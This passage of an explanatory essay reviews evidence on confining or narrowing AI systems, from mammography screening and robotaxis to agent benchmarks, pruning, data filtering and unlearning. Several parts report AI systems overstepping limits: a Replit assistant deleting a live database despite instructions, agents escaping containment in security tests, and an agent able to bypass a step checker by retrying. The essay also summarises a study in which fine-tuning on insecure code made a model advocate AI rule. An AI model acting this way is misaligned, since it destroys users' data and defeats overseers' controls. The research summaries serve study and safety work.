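| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The number of readings fell by 44% and the number of cancers found rose. Some of the extra cancers might have grown too slowly ever to cause harm, so finding more doesn't by itself show that screening is better. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. They include the cancers that screening missed.

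The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new method if it could not plausibly be more than 20% worse, and it passed narrowly. The result, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, shows that the clinics could drop nearly half of the readings without missing many more cancers. They may have missed fewer, but the result doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, since the interval includes 1.

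This is strong evidence for a confined system working with a radiologist, but weaker evidence for the software alone, because no group in the trial went without a radiologist. A low score could do harm by removing the second reader, but a radiologist still had a chance to catch each of the software's mistakes. The trial also took place in one region of Sweden, with one AI product and experienced radiologists. The sepsis alarm's scores meant different things in different hospitals, which is a reason to repeat the trial elsewhere before assuming the same result.

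### Eye screening in Thai clinics

An older case shows how an accurate model can be poorly suited to the place where people use it. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Thailand had too few specialists to check everyone at risk. Google developed a model that detected the damage in photographs of the eye with more than 90% accuracy. Nurses in 11 clinics began using it, and in 2020 Emma Beede and colleagues at Google reported what they saw there.

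The model was built to reject any photograph too poor to judge. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838, or 21%. Many clinics could not darken the room where nurses took the pictures, so the images were dim or blurred. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected a photograph in which they could see a healthy eye, or one with a small blur in a corner. Because patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic, which could mean a day off work, some nurses discouraged patients from taking part. The software ran on remote servers, and when one clinic's connection failed for two hours, staff could screen only about half the patients they had expected.

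The model performed well by the standard of premise 3, because it detected inputs unlike those it could handle and rejected them instead of guessing. But each rejected photograph left work for a health service that had adopted the model because it was short of specialists. The developers had restricted the domain to clear photographs from a well-run screening room, and a fifth of the photographs taken in these clinics fell outside it.

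The main weakness lay outside the model. In a later Thai study of 7,651 patients, which Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues published in 2022, the model identified 91% of those whose sight was at risk and correctly cleared 95% of the others, about as well as specialists did. Better lighting, or allowing nurses to overrule a rejection, might have helped the first clinics more than a more accurate network.

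### Crediting the software, the limits and the people

Waymo's low crash rate comes mostly from the car's own driving. The human benchmark leaves out freeways and snow, as Waymo's record does, so limits on where the cars go explain little of the difference between Waymo's crash rate and that of human drivers. Keeping cars parked in bad weather may help slightly, because people do crash on those days. Remote agents can't explain much of the difference either. They need seconds to read and answer a question, but a driver running a red light leaves the car only a second or two to react, and Waymo improves on human drivers most at intersections.

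Not all of that driving skill is learned. The cars also have maps, sensors that cover every direction and rules against speeding, and they never drive drunk. No published test separates the effects of these advantages from those of the trained networks, so the record shows that the whole vehicle is reliable in ordinary traffic but not how much of that reliability comes from learning.

Restrictions and human assistance contribute more when something unusual happens, and their record is much more mixed. Remote agents help the cars through odd situations every day, but one gave a wrong answer about a school bus and others could not keep up during a power cut. Restrictions ended the freeway incidents only by taking the cars off the freeway. Waymo usually added a restriction after something had gone wrong, because nobody had known that the domain needed it. For premise 2, this means that a company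 can limit the roads and weather its cars drive in and still not know every kind of input they will meet. It finds out by driving, and the harm done in the meantime depends on how the car behaves when it is wrong.

In the Swedish trial, people had time to consider each decision before it took effect. The trial is therefore the most convincing of these cases as a working service, but it tells us the least about what the software could do alone.

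## Language-model agents confined to one job

Engineers built Waymo's driver and the Swedish mammogram software for one job each. Many companies now instead take a language model that can already write code, translate contracts and discuss medicine, and give it a single job, such as handling an airline's bookings. They usually leave the model unchanged. The company writes instructions describing the job, connects the model to a short list of software tools, and sets permissions for what those tools can read or change. If this worked well enough, companies could get the reliability that people claim for narrow systems without building a narrow system.

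### Fifteen models on two sets of tasks

Rabanser and colleagues divided reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and limited harm, and measured it in 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The first set of tasks, from τ-bench, covered a single job, airline customer service. Other researchers had found errors, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. The second set was 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning.

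Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Where a model allowed it, the researchers switched off the random choice of words, so the remaining differences came from sources such as rounding errors and varying server load. They then reworded each request in five ways, altered the names and formats that the tools used, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After finishing a task, each agent rated its confidence.

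Their consistency score, (2*p* − 1)², measures how consistent an agent's results are from run to run, where *p* is its probability of success. The score is 1 minus the variance, *p*(1 − *p*), divided by its maximum of 0.25, which occurs when *p* is one half. For *p* = 0.9, the variance is 0.09, or 36% of the maximum, so the score is 0.64.

With five runs per task, the score is coarse. An agent gets 0.36 for a task if it succeeds in four runs and 1 if it succeeds in all five. If an agent's true success rate were 90% on every task, its average score from five runs would be about 0.71, slightly higher than it would be over many runs.

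Over the 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA, and it rose less than accuracy on both. Consistency stayed low for every model. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Most coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but many did worse when a customer's request was reworded without changing its meaning. Newer agents' confidence was a better guide to which of their attempts had failed on the airline tasks, but it did not noticeably improve on GAIA and got worse there for some of the newest models.

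Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the structure of the airline tasks makes consistent behaviour easier, while open-ended tasks offer more ways to fail. They offer this only as a possible explanation, and the two sets of tasks differ in more than breadth. An airline agent talks to a simulated customer and changes a database, while a GAIA agent does research with a browser and can run its own code. The researchers also used different software to run the agents on each set. GAIA may be harder too, and within GAIA the agents' confidence was somewhat less informative on the harder tasks. The researchers had also removed faulty airline tasks, which by itself raised measured predictability for almost every agent, because an agent that is confident and correct is scored as overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

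The result is consistent with the claim that confining an agent to one job makes it more reliable, but it doesn't test that claim. A test would have to keep the model and the task the same and change only the confinement.

### How companies confine their agents

Companies that deploy agents behave as if confinement helps. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed the teams behind 20 systems, between April and November 2025. Their main figures come from the 86 survey responses about systems in full or trial use. Among the 60 respondents who gave a number of steps, 68% said their agent takes at most ten before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five.

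Sixteen of the 20 teams had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It decides how to carry out each stage but doesn't choose the stages. Another agent investigates faults in live software. It can read the system and write a report, but an engineer has to make any repair. Some agents work in a sealed copy of the system until their output passes fixed checks, and others have only the access rights of the employee they are helping. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in a sealed copy.

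The teams told Pan and colleagues that they gave up some capability in exchange for control, though some chose their step limits partly for speed. Their accounts are good evidence of why they chose the limits but much weaker evidence that the limits work. Nobody removed a limit and counted the failures, and the sample leaves out confined agents that failed before anyone used them. Companies may also pick easy jobs for their agents, which would explain some of the success. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no formal set of test tasks, so many could not have measured the effect of the limits themselves.

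In theory, a step limit should help. A person who checks and corrects the work every ten steps provides the kind of reset that cut the bound on compounding errors by 90% when engineers divided a 100-step task into ten parts. But checking takes labour, and the amount depends on the agent. In *READY or Not* (2026), a test of 16 agent systems on 750 cases, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy when working alone, 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, probably because Sonnet 5's failures were easier to identify in advance.

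### Fewer tools

Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, came close to the missing test by varying only the tools an agent could see. They gave four models 102 simple office tasks, such as moving tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 pm. The agent has to search the calendar for the appointment and then update it. Tools for creating and deleting appointments also look relevant but don't help.

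| Tools visible at each step | Average number | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 83% |
| The ten that best match the request's wording | 10 | 72% |
| The five that best match the request's wording | 5 | 61% |
| Every tool that the agent has the information to use | 5.7 | 65% |
| The tools still needed to finish the task | 1.9 | 99% |
| Only the tool needed next | 1 | 99% |

Shortening the list did not by itself improve results. The model did worse with five tools chosen by keyword than with all 100, partly because the right tool was sometimes missing. The successful filters used a record of what each tool needs and produces to work out which tools would lead to the goal. When such a filter leaves only one tool, the model just has to fill in details like the date, so the filter has done most of the planning.

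How much the filter helped depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 48% of the tasks when it could see every tool and 94% when it could see only the next one. Claude Sonnet 4 completed all of them either way, though it made fewer wrong choices with the filter. Stronger models may therefore gain little reliability from a shorter list of tools, at least on tasks this simple. The tools were simulated and returned prepared answers, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a real calendar fails to respond or the filter's record of a tool is wrong.

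### Smaller steps

Agents can also misapply long written procedures. A hospital may assign patients to complex care if they have a high risk score *or* have recently needed urgent treatment. An agent working through thousands of words of instructions and records may read "or" as "and". It may also give weight to the referring doctor's request for another programme, which is irrelevant to that decision.

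Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet*, had a large language model convert such procedures into small steps. Each step receives only the information it needs, and ordinary software controls which step comes next. For example, the agent for complex care decisions receives the risk score and the record of urgent treatment but not the doctor's letter. The researchers compared this method with giving the same model the original text, using 488 cases from 11 procedures.

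| Model doing the work | Whole procedure as text | Procedure rewritten as clearer text | Small steps run by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 62% | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46% | 46% | 82% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60% | 76% | 85% |

The middle column shows that clearer wording explains only part of the gain, and for one model none of it. Consistency improved more than the average. An agent following the text got about 16% of the 25 medical cases right in all ten runs, while one following the small steps got about 72%.

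This is the best evidence here that confining a general model can make it more reliable, but the gain was uneven. On warehouse inspection, Qwen3-235B fell from 80% with the text to 50% with the steps. The small steps also both narrow what the agent sees and stop it from choosing the order of work, and the results don't show how much each change contributed.

Dividing a job among agents can also lose information. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) tested agents that check a bank's new customers for signs of money laundering. In one task, a customer has the same name as a politician whose accounts need extra scrutiny, but a different date of birth and nationality, so the agent should approve the account. A single agent doing the whole job had no handoffs in which to lose such a fact. When three agents worked in sequence, each passing on a written summary, those written by one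 fairly weak model, Qwen2.5-32B, omitted the crucial fact in 9 of 16 cases. When a coordinating agent handed out assignments to others, the reports omitted it in 22 of 26.

Depending on which fact was missing, the last agent could wrongly approve or wrongly stop a customer. A stronger model, GPT-4.1 mini, lost the fact in only 1 of 30 cases and 1 of 18. Both models almost always failed the full task, even when a single agent did all the work, so the experiment shows how dividing the task can do harm but not how often it would harm a competent agent.

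The two results are compatible. In Xu and colleagues' system, the procedure lists the information that later steps will need, and the software delivers it. In Li and Wang's system, an agent writes a summary and decides what to leave out. Narrow steps seem to work when someone has specified what information each step must pass to the next, which is easier for a settled procedure than for an unusual complaint.

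### Limits in words and limits in software

A company can tell an agent not to delete customer records, or it can give the agent an account that has no permission to delete them. The account limit works whether or not the model understands it, but the model may misread a written instruction, lose track of it or act against it. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

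Even a correct and complete procedure may help an agent little if it exists only as instructions. In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) converted three customer-service policies into step-by-step charts and tested several ways of using them with GPT 5.4. In one version, the agent had the chart in its own instructions. In another, a second copy of the model followed the conversation, tracked which steps the agent had completed, and told it what to do next. They also tested a checker that had only the original policy text. The table shows how many tasks the agent got right in all four runs.

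| Job | No help | Chart in the agent's instructions | Checker without the chart | Checker with the chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | 23 | 24 | 26 | 31 |
| Retail (40 tasks) | 23 | 14 | 23 | 29 |
| Telecoms (40 tasks) | 10 | 13 | 14 | 27 |

Giving the agent the chart alone barely helped in two jobs and clearly made results worse in the third. A checker without the chart also helped little, so the large gains required both the chart and the checker. The gains were largest in telecoms, where more of the policy concerns the order of steps, such as finding a fault before telling the customer how to fix it.

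The agent can still get past Kang and colleagues' checker. If the agent tries to change a record before completing the required steps, the software removes that attempt and sends advice, but only once before the customer's next message. An agent that ignored the advice and immediately tried again would succeed. The agents did better because they usually followed the advice, but an agent misled by a hostile customer might not.

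Pan, Hong and Xie, writing about reliability engineering, recommend describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior employee's but trusting the agent no more than unknown software. They say the job description must be turned into permissions and independent checks that the agent "cannot waive". This is straightforward when a rule depends on facts that software can look up. For example, a booking system can refuse any refund larger than the ticket price.

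Many rules about staying in a domain are harder to enforce through permissions. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that answers questions about a clinical research platform's settings. A user may ask it which treatment to choose. Answering could break professional or legal rules even if the advice were correct, and limiting the assistant's permissions would not prevent this, because it only has to write a reply. The company providing the assistant has to rely on the model to recognise the question and decline, or on another learned system to check its answers. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tests that ability. It uses instructions alone to turn a model into 21 single-purpose agents, then measures whether each one answers questions within its purpose and refuses others, including disguised ones.

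Enforced limits also don't prevent mistakes made within them. In the airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues studied, the most common rule violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. An agent needs the power to issue refunds to do that job, so removing that power would change the job.

Barriers can also fail. Pan, Hong and Xie cite 2026 reports, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic, of security tests in which agents defeated their containment, or used an available way out, and affected real systems. The tests ran with the ordinary safeguards reduced or switched off, but the reports still count against the first half of premise 3, that the system stays inside its domain, when only an imperfect barrier keeps it there.

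### General competence in a narrow job

Instructions and permissions affect what a model does with its abilities, but they don't remove any of those abilities, because the network's weights stay the same. A model working as an airline agent can still write a program or explain a disease, and new instructions would turn it into a programmer or a medical adviser. AlphaGo is different because it has no abilities outside Go.

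The job often requires that wider competence. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that even an agent that only books flights encounters airline websites with different layouts, prices and payment procedures. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave models 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online shop for computer parts. The best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of them in December 2025. Later models may well do better, and the shop was built by Surge AI, the researchers' employer. The individual failures still show what the job demands.

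Weaker models made clerical errors, such as entering a customer's loyalty level where the software expected a customer number. Stronger models mostly failed to draw conclusions that the instructions didn't spell out. One task was to find support requests that staff should have filed as returns. A customer had written that a child bought something without permission, the package had arrived a few hours earlier, and the family needed its money back. GPT-5 retrieved the message but did not list it, although a refund for a delivered package means a return.

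In another task, a customer wanted a graphics card from "Vortex Labs", which the shop's database listed as one word. Three models searched for the two-word name, found nothing and reported that the shop didn't sell those cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspect and searched by product name instead. Serving this customer required doubting an unexpected answer, a skill that isn't specific to computer parts.

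A good procedure can reduce how much of this competence the agent must supply. Xu and colleagues ran the medical cases with six models of very different sizes. The best model got 60% right when given the procedure as text, while the worst got 72% when software ran the procedure in small steps. Part of the competence was now in the steps, which a large general model had prepared from instructions written by experts. The agent still had to supply the rest. In one procedure for vetting businesses, the agent must decide whether a mismatch between a company's name and its website is a typing error or a sign of fraud, and every model got more than a third of those cases wrong even with the small steps. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the judgement that the procedure requires, which dividing it into steps doesn't provide.

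An agent like this therefore adds no support for premise 4, however reliable it is. If it gets past its limits, it can also use its other general abilities, whereas a Go program can do very little outside Go. For people who want narrow systems mainly to limit harm, this is the main weakness of confining a general model from the outside. To remove the unwanted abilities, engineers would have to change the model itself or train a different one.

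## Experiments in building narrow models

Researchers can test premise 4 directly by trying to build a model that does one job well and little else. They can train it on that job alone, or train a general model and remove what the job doesn't need.

### A hard problem built from easy ones

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, asked when a network can learn a narrow skill from examples of that skill alone. In their task, the network had to say whether certain positions in a string of 0s and 1s held an odd or even number of 1s. It also had to discover which positions counted.

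Suppose one task is to tell whether positions 1, 3 and 4 of the string 10110010 hold an odd or even number of 1s. They hold three, so the answer is odd. A second task does the same for positions 2, 7 and 8, which hold one 1, so the answer is also odd. A harder task covers all six positions, which hold four 1s, so the answer is even. A network that can already solve both easier tasks doesn't have to find the six positions from scratch, because it can combine the two answers, and two odd numbers always add up to an even one.

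The strings had 64 positions. Each of four easy problems involved counting over a separate set of 4 positions, and the hard problem involved counting over all 16 of those positions. Extra digits at the start of each input indicated which problem to solve. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mix of the five problems and another 40 on the hard problem alone. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of the 40 networks with mixed training had learned the hard problem, most of them within 200 million. None of the networks trained on the hard problem alone learned it, even though all of their examples were hard ones, compared with a fifth of those in the mix.

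The hard problem is difficult to learn directly because a partly correct rule does no better than guessing. A network that has found 15 of the 16 positions is still right only half the time, since the digit it ignores decides the answer and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Training depends on small changes that reduce the error, and here almost none do. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose 4. Finding four groups of 4 separately therefore means searching about 2.5 million possibilities, after which the network only has to combine four answers. Such problems also get much harder for networks as the number of positions grows, even though networks don't check the possibilities one by one.

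Michaud and colleagues suggest that the networks solve the easy problems in one layer and combine the answers in the next. In line with this, networks with two hidden layers (stages of calculation between input and output) learned much faster than those with one. Only 19 of 40 single-layer networks learned the hard problem, and widening them to match the size of the two-layer networks didn't help. But single-layer networks trained on the mix of problems still did better than any network trained on the hard problem alone, so combining answers across layers can't fully explain the advantage of mixed training.

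This result is evidence that the best training for a narrow skill is not always narrow. It is much weaker evidence that a narrow skill needs general competence, because the extra examples that helped were parts of the hard problem, and nothing in the experiment suggests that examples from unrelated subjects would have helped. Engineers who know the parts of a skill can add them to the training and still get a fairly narrow model, but they are less likely to know the parts of a skill like handling an unusual complaint.

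Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and don't know whether real tasks show effects this strong. They point out that driverless cars don't need training on a broad collection of text. KataGo became superhuman by playing only Go, perhaps because its early games against a weak copy of itself gave it easy problems to start with.

### Cutting a trained network down

When a skill needs broad training, engineers could train a network broadly and then delete the parts the job doesn't need, which is called pruning. Pruning is easy if each skill has its own neurons, the units in a network that combine several numbers into one and pass on the result.

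Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two families of puzzles, each with three easy problems and a hard one that combined them. They then tried to preserve the networks' ability to solve one hard problem, A, while removing their ability to solve the other, B. They switched off each neuron in turn, measured how much the error on A changed, and then deleted neurons, starting with those that had changed the error least.

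Accuracy on A fell quickly, though a little more training on A could restore it. B was harder to remove. Even after the researchers deleted as many neurons as they could without losing A, a little training often restored part of B, which suggests that the two skills shared neurons. In other networks, which differed only in their width or random starting values, the same procedure removed B permanently.

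They had more success when they trained the network further on A with a penalty for every neuron it kept in use. The quantity to minimise was

error on A + λ × (sum, over all neurons, of √(sum of the squares of the neuron's weights)),

where the weights are the adjustable numbers attached to a neuron and λ sets how much the penalty matters. A neuron with weights of 3 and 4 adds √(9 + 16) = 5 to the sum, and one with weights of 0.3 and 0.4 adds 0.5. Reducing a neuron's contribution from 0.5 to 0.4 saves as much as reducing it from 5 to 4.9, so the pressure to shrink doesn't ease off as a neuron gets smaller. A neuron that A doesn't need therefore shrinks to almost nothing. One that A does need keeps its weights, because losing them would raise the error. After 10,000 steps of this training, A survived heavier pruning, and the researchers could not bring B back at any level of pruning.

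They next tried handwritten digits. They started with a network that recognises all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy and pruned it to recognise only the even ones, aiming for 97%. The pruned networks reached that target with fewer examples than small networks trained from scratch or distilled from the large one, not counting the examples used to train the large network. Only pruning could reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 neurons. Slightly bigger networks could also reach 97% after training on nothing but even digits, so training on all ten digits first wasn't necessary.

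In the largest test, Michaud and colleagues narrowed Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta language model with about a billion parameters, to predicting Python code. They deleted between half and 95% of its neurons and at least half of the channels that carry information between layers, then trained what was left on Python files. For a given model size and amount of Python text, the pruned models predicted Python better than models trained from scratch or distilled from a larger Llama. The researchers call this finding tentative, partly because they didn't tune the training settings for each model size.

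Deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts least relevant to Python. Choosing by relevance gave an early lead, but further training closed the gap. In one comparison, the model pruned by relevance had returned to the original model's error of about 1.3, while the randomly pruned model was at 1.301. This suggests that Llama has no separate set of Python neurons. However, the researchers only estimated each part's relevance, because switching off every part in turn would have taken too much computing. In a sample they checked, the estimates matched the true effect of deletion fairly well for neurons, with a correlation of 0.80, but hardly at all for the channels between layers, with a correlation of 0.05, so a more accurate measure of relevance might have beaten random choice.

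Michaud and colleagues didn't measure what the digit and Python models could still do outside their domains. The even-digit network may still have most of what is needed to recognise a 7, and the Python model may still answer some questions about Roman history correctly. The experiments therefore show that a much smaller network can keep a skill, but not that the smaller network is narrow.

Whether pruning can ever produce strong narrow models depends on what makes general models capable. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. If a general model is a large collection of specialised mechanisms, engineers should in principle be able to move the ones needed for a single job into a small model. If its ability instead comes from a single method that it applies to everything, a narrow model of equal strength could be very hard to make. Entangled skills in a tiny network are consistent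 with either possibility, because separate mechanisms can share neurons.

### Leaving a subject out of the training text

A more modest aim is to build a model that is general except for one subject. For example, a company that lets anyone download its model may want it to lack any knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. Such a model is still general, so building one can't confirm premise 4, but the attempt tests whether one kind of competence can be separated from the rest.

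The most direct method is data filtering, which removes the subject from the training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) started with a list of terms common in papers on risky biology. Documents with too few of these terms, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training data. A classifier checked the rest and rejected those that were about the unwanted subject. Because most documents never reached the classifier, filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and rejected every document it would have checked.

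O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered text and tested them with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, when random guessing should score 25%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer without being given the question. They also used a format that never shows the model the possible answers side by side, and in that format the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, the filtered models did about as well as a model trained on the unfiltered text.

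O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a model false biology by adding documents with the facts changed. This didn't reliably lower its scores, and often raised them. The researchers suspect that even wrong documents taught the model enough about biology to guess better.

The filtered models' ignorance was fairly durable. It withstood more than ten times as much deliberate retraining as protections added after training did. Retraining on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid those protections but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

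Filtering out whole documents about an unwanted subject is crude, because documents about other things can still teach a model a little of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that the early language model GPT-2 learned basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the training program ignored the model's errors on them. In one variant, it also replaced those tokens with a blank. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and wanted the model to retain its knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

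For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens preserved more biology than filtering documents. With token filtering, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss on biology, other sciences or the humanities. Filtering also had a stronger effect on larger models, which matters because the models that most need filtering are much larger than these.

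Rathi and Radford's models could learn to refuse medical questions despite knowing no medicine, and they generalised from this training better than an unfiltered model did. Lenat and Feigenbaum's skin program, by contrast, couldn't tell that a car was outside its field. A model can apparently recognise a subject without being competent in it, which eases the conflict between premises 3 and 4, at least for subjects with a distinctive vocabulary.

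### Confining a subject to removable parts

A filter must find nearly every passage on the subject being removed, and a developer who wants versions of a model that leave out different subjects must train each one separately. Gradient routing avoids both problems. The model trains on all the data, but updates from one kind of data can change only certain parts of the network. Engineers then delete or switch off those parts.

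In a small demonstration in *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuild the pictures from them. During training, pictures of 0 to 4 could change only how the network used the first 16 numbers, and pictures of 5 to 9 could change only how it used the last 16. The researchers then trained a separate network to rebuild the pictures from the last 16 numbers alone. It could rebuild 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced almost the same image every time, because nearly all the information about those digits was in the first 16 numbers.

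Routing also collects related material that nobody has labelled. Cloud and colleagues routed a single word, "California", to one internal channel of a language model. After training, that channel was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. They call this absorption. Once part of a network has begun to specialise in a subject, further examples of that subject tend to change mainly that part.

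Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how far absorption can make up for missing labels. They trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, routed the Spanish to a small part of the network, and then deleted that part. In one test they left 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. If they had filtered the data instead, the model would have trained on all of the unlabelled Spanish as ordinary text.

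They then removed biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved one of its 32 attention heads (the components that relate words to one another) and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for articles labelled as biology. At any given level of general performance, the resulting model did worse on biology than models trained on filtered data. It needed about 5% more computing to reach the same general performance. Retraining it to recover the lost biology took as long as it did for a model trained on strictly filtered data.

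Simple filtering that removed only the biology articles also made a model worse at predicting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Shilov and colleagues expected this, because those subjects depend partly on biology. Even a clean removal of biology would therefore make an assistant for chemists slightly worse at chemistry.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small removable module to each layer for every sensitive subject. In a test on children's stories, a model with the module for stories about aliens switched on predicted those stories as well as an ordinary model did after 99% of its training. With the module for stories about deadlines switched off, it predicted those only as well as an ordinary model did after 61%. The equivalent figures for a filtered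 model were 99% on the alien stories and 65% on the deadline stories.

Roland and colleagues repeated the test with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM again came close to filtering, and a single training run could produce a model with any combination of the four subjects. The gap on removed subjects widened with model size, probably because small models mostly learn ordinary language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger ones also learn the details of each subject. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, calls the results preliminary and has not used GRAM in any of its production models.

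### Removing a subject after training

Unlearning removes an ability or body of knowledge from a trained model, which takes much less computation than training a new one. One common method, representation misdirection, trains the model so that text on the unwanted subject produces meaningless internal activity, while other text produces the same activity as before. Another method trains the model to spread probability as evenly as possible across all possible next words in unwanted text.

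These methods can cause a large drop in performance at first, but Roland and colleagues found that a little retraining reversed most of it. When Shilov and colleagues removed biology from their Wikipedia model, routing withstood seven times as much retraining as representation misdirection did. Unlearning is probably easy to reverse because it leaves most of the old mechanism in place. O'Brien and colleagues cite Jain and colleagues, who concluded that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples) usually adds a thin "wrapper" around an ability, which more fine-tuning can remove. The neuron penalty in Michaud and colleagues' toy networks seems to have dismantled the mechanism itself, but nobody knows whether it would do so in a large language model.

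Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, moved the unlearning into the original training. They filtered out documents with much medical content, then used some of them after every 50 ordinary training steps for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They compared this with other methods on models with about a billion adjustable numbers. The table's middle columns show how much the model's penalty on correct answers rose compared with a model trained on unfiltered data, so a higher number means more ability lost. The last column shows how much retraining each model needed to predict medical text as well as the unfiltered model.

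| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects | Retraining needed, compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 1 |
| Filtering tokens | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 2.2 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 1.5 |
| Filtering documents, with reverse steps during training | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 20 |

Unlearning after training did the most immediate damage to the model's medical knowledge, but was almost as easy to undo as filtering alone. The reverse steps did nearly as much damage, lasted far longer and preserved more knowledge of biology. Their advantage in durability also grew with the size of the model. Even the most durable model caught up at predicting medical text after retraining on about a ten-thousandth as much text as its original training had used. It recovered more slowly at answering medical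 questions, but even twenty times as much retraining text may still be a small amount.

### Facts and reasoning skills

Each subject in these experiments has its own recognisable text, so a classifier can find an article about virology and a developer can leave it out of the training data. It's much harder to identify the documents that teach a model to compare two dates, notice an exception or follow an argument, because documents on almost every subject give practice in these skills.

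O'Brien and colleagues wrote biology questions that are difficult for a non-expert but easy for anyone who has the summary of the right paper. The filtered models could answer them when given the summary, so filtering had removed the facts but left the ability to read and apply them. Filtering therefore protects less against misuse when the missing facts are easy to look up. Some of the unlearning methods prevented the models from using the summary, so combining them with filtering gave wider protection, but none of the combinations withstood retraining and a supplied summary together.

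O'Brien and colleagues instead distinguish knowledge from tendencies. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small share of its training documents, but works less well for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, which don't depend on precise facts. This leaves open how filtering would affect a reasoning skill, which also doesn't depend on a small set of documents but is much more useful to keep.

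The Lisp module is the closest any of these methods came to removing a skill. But the main training data included code in many other languages, so a model without the module could presumably still program. Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted Lisp but didn't test whether it could solve a programming problem explained to it. They also warn that when a wanted and an unwanted ability overlap heavily, no method may be able to separate them.

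The difficult case for premise 4 is the reverse of all this. An airline's agent would have to keep its arithmetic, reading and ability to follow rules, but only as far as bookings require. None of these experiments left a general model with a strong skill of that kind while showing that its wider reasoning was gone. The theorems on world models also imply that an agent that must complete many long tasks needs an accurate model of its surroundings, which limits how much knowledge anyone could remove without harming its work.

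### Narrow training with broad effects

Companies often adapt a general model to one job by fine-tuning it on examples from that job. This doesn't necessarily make the model narrower, and it can change how the model behaves outside that job. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer didn't mention. The model learned to write insecure code, but when they asked it about unrelated matters, it sometimes gave dangerous advice or said that AI should rule over people. On a set of selected questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

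The flawed code alone was not enough to cause this. When Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the same code had no such effect. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect either. A plausible explanation is that the model had become more like someone who would secretly give a customer bad code, and that such a person also behaves badly in other ways.

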